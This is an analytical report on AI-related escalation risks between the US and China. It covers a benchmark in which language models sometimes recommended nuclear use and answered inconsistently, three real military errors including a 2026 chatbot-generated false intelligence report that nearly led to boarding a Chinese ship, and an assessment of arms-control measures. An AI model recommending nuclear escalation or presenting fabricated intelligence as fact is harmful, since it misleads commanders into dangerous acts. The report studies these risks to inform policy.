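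When asked each crisis prompt five times, the models gave the same answer every time for only 43% of prompts. For 24% of prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear option in others. DeepSeek did so for 42% of prompts and Gemini for 13%. An officer who asked only once would not notice these changes. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

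The wording had less effect than the country. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike significantly raised the share of nuclear options for three of the eight models. The largest increase was 8.3 percentage points, for DeepSeek.

These results are weak evidence about how real command systems would behave. The models answered multiple-choice questions in English, with no radar or satellite data to interpret and no officers to question their advice. They also could not choose to wait for more information, which might be the best response to a suspected false alarm. No human experts answered the same questions, so nobody knows whether people would have been more cautious or more consistent. Much stronger models have since replaced those tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the study did not include the specially configured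 systems a military would probably use.

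## Three real errors: Taiwan in 2016, India and Pakistan in 2022, a Chinese ship in 2026

Benchmarks and war games are a poor guide to what officers do after a real accidental missile launch or false intelligence report. Three errors from the past ten years give better evidence, though none involved a Chinese missile and only the latest involved modern AI.

### Taiwan, July 2016

On the morning of 1 July 2016, sailors were testing the missile system of a small Taiwanese warship docked at the Zuoying naval harbour in Kaohsiung. The test should have been a simulation, but a petty officer fired a live Hsiung Feng III, a supersonic anti-ship missile. A navy official said the operators "did not follow standard procedure", according to the Taipei Times' *Probe after missile blunder in Strait* (2016).

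DW's *Taiwan admits accidental missile launch* (2016) reported that the missile flew about 75 kilometres and hit a 60-ton trawler near the Penghu islands about two minutes after launch. The missile passed through the boat without exploding and sank, but it killed the captain, Huang Wen-chung, and injured the other three people on board. Baird Maritime's *Rogue Taiwanese missile sparks speculation* says the missile can carry a warhead with a delayed fuse, designed to explode deep inside a large ship. That may be why it did not explode in a trawler.

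Once in the air, the missile probably worked as designed. It uses its own radar to find ships, and the trawler may have returned the strongest echo in the area it searched. Nobody stopped it in those two minutes. The navy said the missile did not cross the median line, the unofficial boundary halfway across the Taiwan Strait.

Relations with Beijing were already poor. The week before, China had announced that it had suspended official communication with the government of Taiwan's new president, Tsai Ing-wen. Beijing still responded to the launch only with words. Zhang Zhijun, then head of China's Taiwan Affairs Office, called the incident serious and said Taiwan owed a responsible explanation.

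Chinese officers may never have had to judge the missile in flight, because the trawler was nearly 200 kilometres from the Chinese coast, too far for a radar there to detect a low-flying missile. By the time Beijing reacted, the missile had sunk and Taiwan had admitted the mistake. The navy's explanation was also easy to believe because nobody would suspect it of attacking a Taiwanese fishing boat on purpose. The explanation would have been harder to accept if the trawler had been Chinese.

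A Taiwanese court later sentenced the petty officer who fired the missile to 18 months in prison, his supervisor to two years and the ship's weapons officer to 14 months, the Liberty Times reported.

No improvement to the seeker would have prevented the launch, but better target recognition might have saved Huang. If the software had rejected every fishing boat, though, the missile might have found nothing to attack and flown on towards the median line until its fuel ran out. Its designers could avoid that by programming it to dive into the sea when it finds no target.

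### India and Pakistan, March 2022

On the evening of 9 March 2022, an Indian air force unit accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. India did not name the type at first, but its air force later identified it in court as a BrahMos, a supersonic missile that India developed with Russia. According to the Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India Pakistan Missile Agreement* (2024), this was the first time a cruise missile from one nuclear-armed state had landed in another. A different kind of missile, fired by the Soviet Union in 1986, had flown far off course and come down in China.

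India first blamed a "technical malfunction" during maintenance, then human error. The air force later told a Delhi court that a road convoy was about to move missiles as part of an inspection, and its commander failed to make sure crews had unplugged the connectors joining each missile to its launcher, the Economic Times reported. The air force also said the crew knew the connectors were live but did not stop the launcher's commander from firing, according to The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024).

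One of the three officers whom India dismissed gives a different account, alleging that colleagues overrode safety messages on the screen and ignored a bright red warning about firing a live weapon. The air force called his allegations against the most senior of those colleagues baseless. If he is right, the launcher's software detected the danger and people overrode it, which is the reverse of automation bias.

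The cause is still not entirely settled. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* points out that India had a financial reason to prefer human error as the explanation, since it had agreed six weeks earlier to sell BrahMos missiles to the Philippines for about $375 million. The missile apparently had no self-destruct mechanism, so nobody could stop it after launch.

#### What Pakistan saw

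Pakistan's air force said it first detected the missile at 18:43:43 local time, 104 kilometres inside India and flying southwest. After another 70 to 80 kilometres, the missile turned northwest towards Pakistan. It crossed the border at 18:46:45 and crashed near the town of Mian Channu at 18:50:29.

At two and a half times the speed of sound, the lower of the speeds Pakistan gave, the missile would have turned about 100 seconds after detection. Pakistani officers then had about 80 seconds before it entered their airspace and five minutes before it hit the ground. They had this much time partly because the missile flew at 12 kilometres, a height at which airliners fly. A radar at the border can detect an object at that height nearly 400 kilometres away. If the missile had flown at 50 metres, the same radar would have given only about half a minute of warning.

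Dawn (2022) reported that a Pakistani military spokesman said the air force had tracked the missile continuously from its launch near Sirsa. Indian officials said it was launched near Ambala, about 175 kilometres from Sirsa. The Federation of American Scientists considers Ambala more likely, because India has a known BrahMos base near there but none near Sirsa. If the missile was launched near Ambala, Pakistan missed roughly the first four minutes of its flight.

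Pakistan's own figures are also hard to reconcile. Pakistan said the missile covered 124 kilometres of its territory in 3 minutes and 44 seconds, an average of about 550 metres per second. That is less than twice the speed of sound at that height, but the air force said the missile flew at two and a half to three times the speed of sound. The missile may have slowed before it crashed, or the tracking may have been less exact than the spokesman claimed.

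#### Why Pakistan did not retaliate

The public does not know what Pakistani officers believed during those minutes. The next day, their spokesman called the object "certainly unarmed" and said it was for India to explain. Officials also said they had not tried to shoot it down because their peacetime procedures differ from their wartime ones.

Bloomberg's *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022) gives a more alarming account. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because an initial assessment suggested something was wrong. Pakistan's army did not respond to Bloomberg's questions. Other reports collected by the Federation of American Scientists say that Pakistan stopped all air traffic for nearly six hours and kept some bases on alert until 14 March.

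Pakistan had good evidence that this was not an ordinary attack. A single missile had damaged some property without exploding, killed nobody and landed far from any important military site. The Stimson Center adds that a ceasefire between the two countries was holding, and that Pakistan was preoccupied with Afghanistan and India with China.

Some of that evidence depended on luck. "Unarmed" suggests a missile with no warhead, but Bloomberg's sources said the missile had not armed itself because it never reached its intended destination. It may therefore have been carrying a live warhead when it came down near Mian Channu. Where it landed may have depended less on luck, since the Federation of American Scientists suggests that India had loaded a wartime route but no real target, much as some nuclear-armed states aim their missiles at the open ocean in peacetime.

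Sources also disagree about whether the missile, a BrahMos, can carry a nuclear warhead. US Air Force intelligence lists it as conventional, but *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* (Kimball, 2022) cites an unnamed Pakistani official who called it nuclear-capable. An opponent can suspect that a missile has a nuclear role even without public evidence that a nuclear version exists.

India did little to remove the uncertainty. It did not use the hotline between the two armies. According to Bloomberg, air force officials shut down other missile systems to prevent further launches. India confirmed the accident only on 11 March, about 48 hours after it happened and a day after Pakistan made it public.

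A 2005 agreement requires India and Pakistan to warn each other before testing a ballistic missile, but it does not cover cruise missiles. Two years after the 2022 accident, the Stimson Center found that the governments had still not extended it. India insists that its cruise missiles are not nuclear, and treating them like ballistic missiles would weaken that claim.

The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation* reported that a lawyer for the Indian government told the Delhi court in March 2023 that the accident "could have led to a situation of war". The lawyer was defending an officer's dismissal and so had a reason to stress how serious the mistake was, but the admission also embarrassed the government.

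### A Chinese ship, spring 2026

The 2026 error began with a question to a chatbot. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) reported that a false document circulated through the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The document said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

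According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst did not notice the mistake and used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which looked like any other when it reached commanders.

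The commanders believed the claim about the cargo. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the intelligence, found that a chatbot had produced the claim, and called off the operation. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that the ship continued on its voyage.

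CNN's account comes from four unnamed people. The Pentagon did not respond to its questions, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. One of the four said the report "almost started a war", but that claim is the least certain part of the story. A forced search would have caused a serious dispute with Beijing, but fighting would have required further decisions, for example by the commander of a Chinese warship sent to protect the vessel.

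American intelligence made a similar mistake without AI in 1993, when it reported that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. US warships followed the ship for weeks, but inspectors who searched it in Saudi Arabia found no such chemicals. The episode angered Beijing for years but did not lead to fighting. With AI, one analyst can produce a convincing false report much faster.

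It also increases the number of such reports. In January 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, the Pentagon announced a plan to give leading AI models to all three million of its military and civilian staff. Suppose analysts use them for 10,000 reports a year, and one in 500 contains a serious false claim. If reviewers catch 95% of those 20 false reports, one still reaches commanders every year. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military had no common rules for checking AI output.

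### Time, crisis and checking

| Error | Time available | Existing crisis | Could anyone check the machine? | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, 2016 | About 2 minutes | Poor relations, no fighting | Not after launch | The missile did not explode and stayed on Taiwan's side |
| India and Pakistan, 2022 | Under 7 minutes from detection to impact | No, a ceasefire was holding | India could not; Pakistan could compare its radar track with the damage | No explosion or deaths, and Pakistani restraint |
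| Chinese ship, 2026 | Not reported, probably hours or more | War with Iran, but not with China | Yes, from the original intelligence | Officials checked before anyone boarded |

Of the three errors, the false report about the ship probably left the most time to check, yet it brought American forces close to a deliberate act against China. A merchant ship at 15 knots covers less than 700 kilometres in a day, so commanders could probably have waited while someone read the evidence behind the report, but they began to act first. The war may have made the report easier to believe, because American officers were already worried about Iran's nuclear programme.

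Nobody could stop either of the two missiles, but the time before impact mattered less than it might seem because neither Beijing nor Islamabad had to decide on a response before the missile landed. They could look at the damage and wait for an explanation. Waiting would be much harder for a defender who feared that the missile was the first of many or that it would destroy a command post.

As with the Taiwanese missile, nobody could correct a Chinese missile with a learning seeker if it selected the wrong target in the last seconds. The 2016 accident is therefore good evidence that a crew's mistake with a missile can kill someone far away. It provides little evidence of how often newer software would select the wrong ship, since the Hsiung Feng III was an older design and the public accounts do not explain why it selected the trawler.

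The Indian accident is more useful for understanding the aftermath of an error. Indian engineers had programmed the missile's route, so they could look up where it should have gone, yet their government still took two days to explain. If a Chinese glider with learned steering turned towards Okinawa, engineers might have to reconstruct what its sensors had detected to explain why. Beijing could still announce within minutes that the launch was a mistake, but Tokyo would have to take that on trust, perhaps while the glider was still in the air.

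The false report about the ship is evidence about the staff work that comes before a launch, but it has no direct bearing on missile guidance. The PLA is seeking software to combine intelligence from many sources, so a Chinese analyst could make the same mistake about an American ship. It is unknown whether a Chinese officer would feel free to question a report that superiors had already accepted. The error happened before September 2026, when Washington and Beijing announced their channel for AI incidents.

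Three cases cannot show how common such errors are. All became public, and none led to war. Taiwan had to explain a fisherman's death, Pakistan announced the Indian launch, and four people told CNN about the Chinese ship. China kept two coast guard deaths quiet for a year after the collision at Scarborough Shoal, so the lack of a known Chinese missile accident is weak evidence that none has happened.

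### The same missile in a real conflict

None of the three errors happened during fighting between the two countries concerned. India's strikes on Pakistani bases in May 2025 did take place during a conflict, but they were deliberate. One target on 10 May was the Nur Khan air base, near Pakistan's capital, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether a BrahMos missile heading for Nur Khan carried a nuclear warhead, according to OHeraldo's *Moment of Crisis*.

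Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons. Sanaullah is a politician and may have exaggerated the danger, but the case is some evidence that leaders can wait even when they have only seconds to decide and are already under attack. This case differs from the 2022 accident because India fired on purpose, so Pakistan did not have to work out whether the launch was a mistake.

A possible error from the same conflict is closer to what an AI-guided missile might do. India sent a loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles while it searches for a target, towards a radar near Sargodha. General Anil Chauhan, who led India's armed forces at the time, said it may have failed to find the radar and instead hit the nearby Kirana Hills, according to Outlook India's *Gen Anil Chauhan Says India Did Not Target Pakistan’s Kirana Hills* (2026). The hills have long been associated with Pakistan's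 nuclear programme.

Chauhan's account is uncertain, and it suits India, because he blames the drone for a hit that might otherwise look like an attack on a nuclear site. If he is right, a weapon searching for its own target struck one of the most sensitive places in Pakistan during a conflict, and the fighting still stopped. He gave this explanation in August 2026, 15 months after the strike, too late to help the Pakistani officers who had to judge it at the time.

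## What the United States and China have agreed, and which of these risks it covers

The United States and China have hotlines, hold regular meetings and have issued several joint statements. These deal mainly with ships, aircraft and orders to use nuclear weapons, and leave out most of what could go wrong with a conventional missile. Having a hotline also doesn't guarantee its use. India had a military hotline with Pakistan in 2022 but did not use it when an Indian missile crossed the border.

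### Ships, aircraft and telephone calls

The two militaries meet regularly to discuss safety at sea under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998. The agreement has no rules for crews, and it had been in place for three years when the two aircraft collided near Hainan.

A 2014 memorandum added rules for ships, and the two governments extended them to aircraft in 2015. Under the rules, crews should keep a safe distance, communicate by radio and avoid simulating attacks, for example by aiming missiles or fire-control radars at each other. The rules are voluntary and apply only to military ships and aircraft, so they don't cover the coast guards. The 180 risky intercepts that the Pentagon counted from 2021 to 2023 all happened after these rules were in place.

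Both arrangements are still in use. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) reported that officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November and reviewed how the two sides had carried out the rules that year. A Chinese expert quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) said such talks could reduce miscalculation. But Beijing cancelled the talks in August 2022, in the same week that it fired missiles over Taiwan, to protest against a visit to the island by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. They did not resume until April 2024.

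The two militaries are also working on a memorandum on crisis communication. After the September 2026 summit in Washington, they agreed to sign it "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). In early November, officials discussed quicker ways to reach each other, as Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reported. By mid-November, the two sides still had not signed the memorandum. Tserkovny (2026), in *The US and China Are Preparing a Memorandum to Prevent Military Incidents*, a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post story, blames the delay on divisions inside the US administration.

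A signed memorandum would not guarantee that either government takes the other's calls. In February 2023, China declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House summary. This is a political statement that does not define human control or provide a way to check compliance.

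The pledge probably required little sacrifice from either side, because at least some senior officers already distrusted the use of AI that Biden and Xi ruled out. In *Assessing the Dangers*, Klare (2023) recalls asking General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI centre, whether he had doubts about AI in nuclear command. Shanahan, who was generally enthusiastic about military AI, replied that this was the one area that gave him pause.

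The pledge also does not cover the mistakes described in earlier sections. Human control prevents a machine from starting a nuclear war alone, but a person could still start one because of a machine's mistake. Suppose China fires a conventional DF-27, American software labels it as nuclear, and a president who believes the label orders a nuclear reply. The United States would still have kept the pledge, because a person made the decision. China would also have kept it if a Chinese leader launched because of a false alarm.

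China would prefer a different agreement, in which the five nuclear-armed states recognised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty promise not to use nuclear weapons first against each other. It proposed this in July 2024. The United States has long refused to make such a promise, partly because its allies rely on American nuclear weapons for protection. Even if it agreed, the promise would not prevent a launch based on a false warning.

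### The dialogue and channel for AI incidents

After the September summit, the two governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue was due to meet by November. The American text uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese text uses "AI". The difference may not matter, since *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that super intelligence is President Trump's preferred name for AI.

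Neither version of the sentence announcing the channel defines an incident or mentions weapons. The channel might be for military accidents, but it might equally be for cyberattacks that use a civilian model. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described the Chinese statement as light on details. It also quoted Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who thought the emphasis on working-level contacts was meant to make stability outlast the leaders' personal friendship.

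Even if a channel covered weapons, a government could use it to report an AI error only after discovering that software was responsible. In the case of the false report about the Chinese ship, that discovery came after aircraft had taken off.

### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. China's account was more general, calling for AI to be "always under human control" (quoted in Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

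Bessent also described the agreement in two inconsistent ways. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any" military decision made by AI, and then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first version would forbid a missile from selecting a ship by itself, and perhaps also automatic defence against incoming missiles. The second would allow both, as long as a person had ordered the wider operation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. Until Beijing confirms it, the agreement is best treated as one American official's account of a conversation.

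Trump and Xi also issued a declaration with Vladimir Putin. The three leaders repeated that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable. Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Klare noted in 2023 that the three countries had no established place to discuss limits on hypersonic weapons, and the dialogue could still provide one.

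China has little reason to accept limits on warhead numbers. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that China has about 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000. Talks about warnings and accidents would require fewer concessions from China, because they would not lock it into a smaller arsenal than its rivals have.

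### Drafting rules in Geneva

On 21 November 2026, governments at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The forum decides by consensus, so China, Russia or the United States could block the result on its own.

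China supports a ban, but on very few weapons. In a 2018 paper for the same forum, it gave five basic characteristics of the weapons it had in mind:

- enough explosive or other means to kill
- no human control at any point while the weapon carries out its task
- no way to stop the weapon once it has started
- killing regardless of conditions, situations and targets
- learning by itself, so that its abilities grow beyond what people expected

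An anti-ship missile with a learning-based seeker clearly has the first characteristic, lethality. It lacks the second, the absence of human control throughout a task, if "task" includes planning, because officers choose the search area and order the launch. Engineers can avoid the third, the impossibility of termination, by adding a self-destruct command. The missile's designers could say that the fourth, indiscriminate effect, does not apply because the seeker looks for warships and rejects other objects, even if it does so poorly. The fifth, evolution through learning, does not apply because engineers fix the software's parameters before launch. If a weapon needs all five characteristics to fall under the ban, China could support the ban and keep every missile described in earlier sections.

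### Testing the measures on four events

| Measure | A DF-26 launcher leaves its base | A glider is in flight | A missile picks the wrong ship | A warning system gives a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 talks and 2014 rules | No | No | Only by discouraging crews from aiming at ships | No |
| Crisis memorandum, not signed by mid-November | Could help officials ask why | Probably too late for regional missiles | Could help explain it afterwards | Could help, if leaders call before acting |
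| 2024 statement on nuclear weapons | No | Covers only a nuclear reply | No | A person must decide, but may believe the alarm |
| AI incident channel | No | Only if software caused the launch or a turn | Yes, if it includes weapons | Only if AI raised the alarm |
| Bessent's account of Shenzhen | No | Unclear | Depends on which version is right | A person would take part in the response |
| Three-way dialogue on nuclear risks | Could discuss it | Could discuss it | Unlikely | Could discuss it |
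| Geneva rules, not yet written | No | Unlikely | Only under a wider definition than China's | No |

The agreements poorly cover the case of a truck-mounted launcher leaving its base, even though officials would have the most time to talk in that case. They might need only a single call to confirm that the launcher is on an exercise. But neither the AI channel nor the 2024 statement applies, because AI is not involved in the truck's departure and nobody has yet decided to use a nuclear weapon.

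A call is much less useful once a missile is in the air. Suppose officials need ten minutes to get two defence ministers and their interpreters on the phone. A DF-17 flying its full range would land about nine minutes after a satellite alert, before the call began. A DF-27 aimed at Hawaii would land about 23 minutes after the alert, leaving 13 minutes to talk, but the call would help only if the American minister believed what the Chinese minister said about the warhead.

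### Marking or separating nuclear missiles

In 2020, Acton proposed that the United States, China and Russia declare whether each type of missile and aircraft is nuclear, conventional or dual-use. For the DF-26, this would only confirm what Washington already believes. It would help more if the three countries privately discussed any visible differences between their nuclear and conventional weapons, or in how they deploy them, as he also proposed.

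China could go further by basing nuclear DF-26s separately or giving them distinctive markings. In the earlier example, with 20 nuclear launchers among 100, ten random strikes had an 89% chance of hitting at least one nuclear missile. If markings let American analysts recognise 19 of the 20, the last one would be among the 81 launchers they took to be conventional, and ten strikes on those 81 would have about a 12% chance (10/81) of hitting it.

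Markings are easy to fake, though, so inspectors would have to check them. China would have a motive to cheat: if American forces avoided launchers marked as nuclear, the PLA could protect its conventional missiles by marking them as nuclear too. New START, the US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, let inspectors use radiation detectors to confirm that an object declared non-nuclear was in fact non-nuclear. China has never accepted such inspections of its nuclear missiles. Even if it did, an inspection would not show what a launcher was carrying months later.

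An opponent may also ignore a real difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. The United States modified its B-1B bombers so they could no longer carry nuclear weapons. Acton recounts that when B-1Bs flew near the Korean Peninsula in 2017, North Korea still described one exercise as a "nuclear bomb dropping drill". That description may have been propaganda, but American officers could not be sure.

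China's main objection would be that separation gives the United States a list of nuclear targets and removes any protection that Chinese conventional missiles get from ambiguity. The United States would have to offer something in return, and Acton thinks it should seriously consider how to address China's fears about the survival of its nuclear forces. The United States would also face awkward questions about its own forces, since every American aircraft with a nuclear mission can carry conventional weapons. It exploited ambiguity during the Berlin blockade of 1948, when it sent "atomic-capable" B-29s to Europe although those aircraft could not carry an atomic bomb.

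Acton thinks states are highly unlikely to give up ambiguous weapons, so his more modest suggestions deserve more attention. The US defence secretary could require a formal assessment of the escalation risk before approving any strike on dual-capable missiles. American planners could assume that each side will sometimes misjudge what the other's missiles carry. When the United States moves conventional weapons that resemble nuclear ones, officials could tell China that the weapons are conventional. China may not believe these assurances, but the United States can take all three steps without China's agreement.

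### Announcing launches

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. China and Russia made a similar agreement in 2009. China and the United States have not announced one, though China warned the United States before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

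Notification would stop officers from mistaking a test for an attack. It is the easiest of these measures to verify, because infrared satellites detect launches and analysts can compare them with the notifications. An agreement would have to go beyond the 1988 categories to cover the DF-17 and DF-26, the missiles that matter most here.

It would have one unwelcome effect. Suppose that in a tense period one launch in 1,000 is an attack, and that China announces 99% of its tests and none of its attacks. The chance that an unannounced launch is an attack is then

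0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 9%

Without notification, the chance for any launch would be 0.1%. The agreement would therefore make most launches less frightening but an unannounced one about 90 times more suspicious. Accidental launches would be among the unannounced ones, since nobody can announce an accident in advance. The agreement would also need to require the launching side to report an accident at once.

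China might object that announcements would reveal how often and where its units train, and the United States might object if the agreement also covered its own regional missiles. Neither country would announce a real strike, so notification would not help with a glider fired in a war.

### Limits on changing targets after launch

A limit on retargeting in flight would address the fear that software could redirect a glider from one country to another. No navy would accept a complete ban, because an anti-ship missile has to follow a moving ship. It would be more realistic to limit how far a missile can move its aim point. At 30 knots, a ship moves about 11 kilometres during a DF-17's 12-minute flight and about 31 kilometres during a subsonic missile's 33-minute flight. A 40-kilometre limit would therefore still allow missiles to attack ships but prevent them from switching from Taiwan to Okinawa.

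A 40-kilometre limit would be harder to apply to gliders that carry air-to-air missiles. Aircraft move so much farther than ships during the glider's flight that the limit would make the weapon almost useless at long range. If China has such a weapon, it would probably refuse the limit.

Nobody could verify the limit from outside. Each government could watch the other's test flights, but a missile that never changed targets in a test might still have software that allows it to. In June 1998, Presidents Clinton and Jiang Zemin made a similarly unverifiable promise not to aim their strategic nuclear missiles at each other's country. Crews could restore the targets quickly and undetected.

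The United States has its own reasons to refuse. Some of its Tomahawk cruise missiles can receive a new target in flight, which lets commanders respond to fresh intelligence. The limit would also help the side that fired the glider more than the defender, who still could not predict its path.

### Asking a person to confirm the target

Requiring a person to approve the target a seeker has selected would reduce the risk of hitting the wrong ship. In the earlier example, the software labelled 4.75 warships and 4 merchant ships as warships, so 46% of its warship labels were wrong. Suppose an operator looking at the seeker's picture rejects 80% of the wrong labels and 5% of the right ones. About 4.5 warships and 0.8 merchant ships would still be labelled as warships, so 15% of the remaining labels would be wrong.

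The benefit shrinks when an enemy jams the link. If half the missiles lose contact and attack anyway, each choosing at random from the available labels, about 30% of all missiles will head for merchant ships. A rule that a missile must dive into the sea when it loses contact would keep the figure at 15% but let an enemy defeat the missiles by jamming them. Both navies would resist such a rule. A hypersonic missile also gives the operator only about 20 seconds to act.

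The United States has not accepted such a strict rule for itself. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can mean judgment before launch. China could adopt the same phrase without changing any missile. An outsider cannot tell from a ship's wreckage whether anyone approved the attack, and neither country would let the other inspect its guidance software.

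A rule about where commanders may fire would be easier to check. The two countries could promise not to fire into declared shipping lanes with missiles that choose their own targets. Satellites and ship-tracking records could show roughly where missiles landed and how much civilian traffic was nearby. China might still refuse if it expected American warships to shelter in those lanes.

### Reporting errors to each other

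The United States and the Soviet Union addressed part of this problem in 1971. They agreed to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects, or showed signs of interference, that could create a risk of nuclear war. They also agreed to report accidents that might lead to a nuclear explosion. A similar agreement between the United States and China could also cover a conventional missile fired by mistake or a seeker that selected the wrong target.

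Such reports would not save the ship, but they could stop its government from treating the hit as a deliberate attack, though only if that government believed the explanation. It could compare the report with its own radar tracks, as Pakistan could in 2022, but it could not easily confirm that software was to blame. A government that had attacked on purpose could falsely claim an AI error. The best evidence would be the seeker's recorded data, if the missile had sent any back, but sharing those data would show an opponent how to fool similar missiles.

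Both governments also dislike admitting mistakes. Beijing stayed silent about its dead at Scarborough Shoal, and the Pentagon did the same about the false ship report. A bilateral channel leaves out Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan, and the ship could belong to any of them. Beijing could tell Washington that its missile had gone astray while Tokyo was still deciding how to respond.

A smaller commitment might be acceptable. Each side could promise to report within an hour if it had not ordered a particular launch or hit, and explain the technical cause later. The early report would reveal nothing about the software. Beijing could also send the same message to Tokyo or Manila through its embassies.
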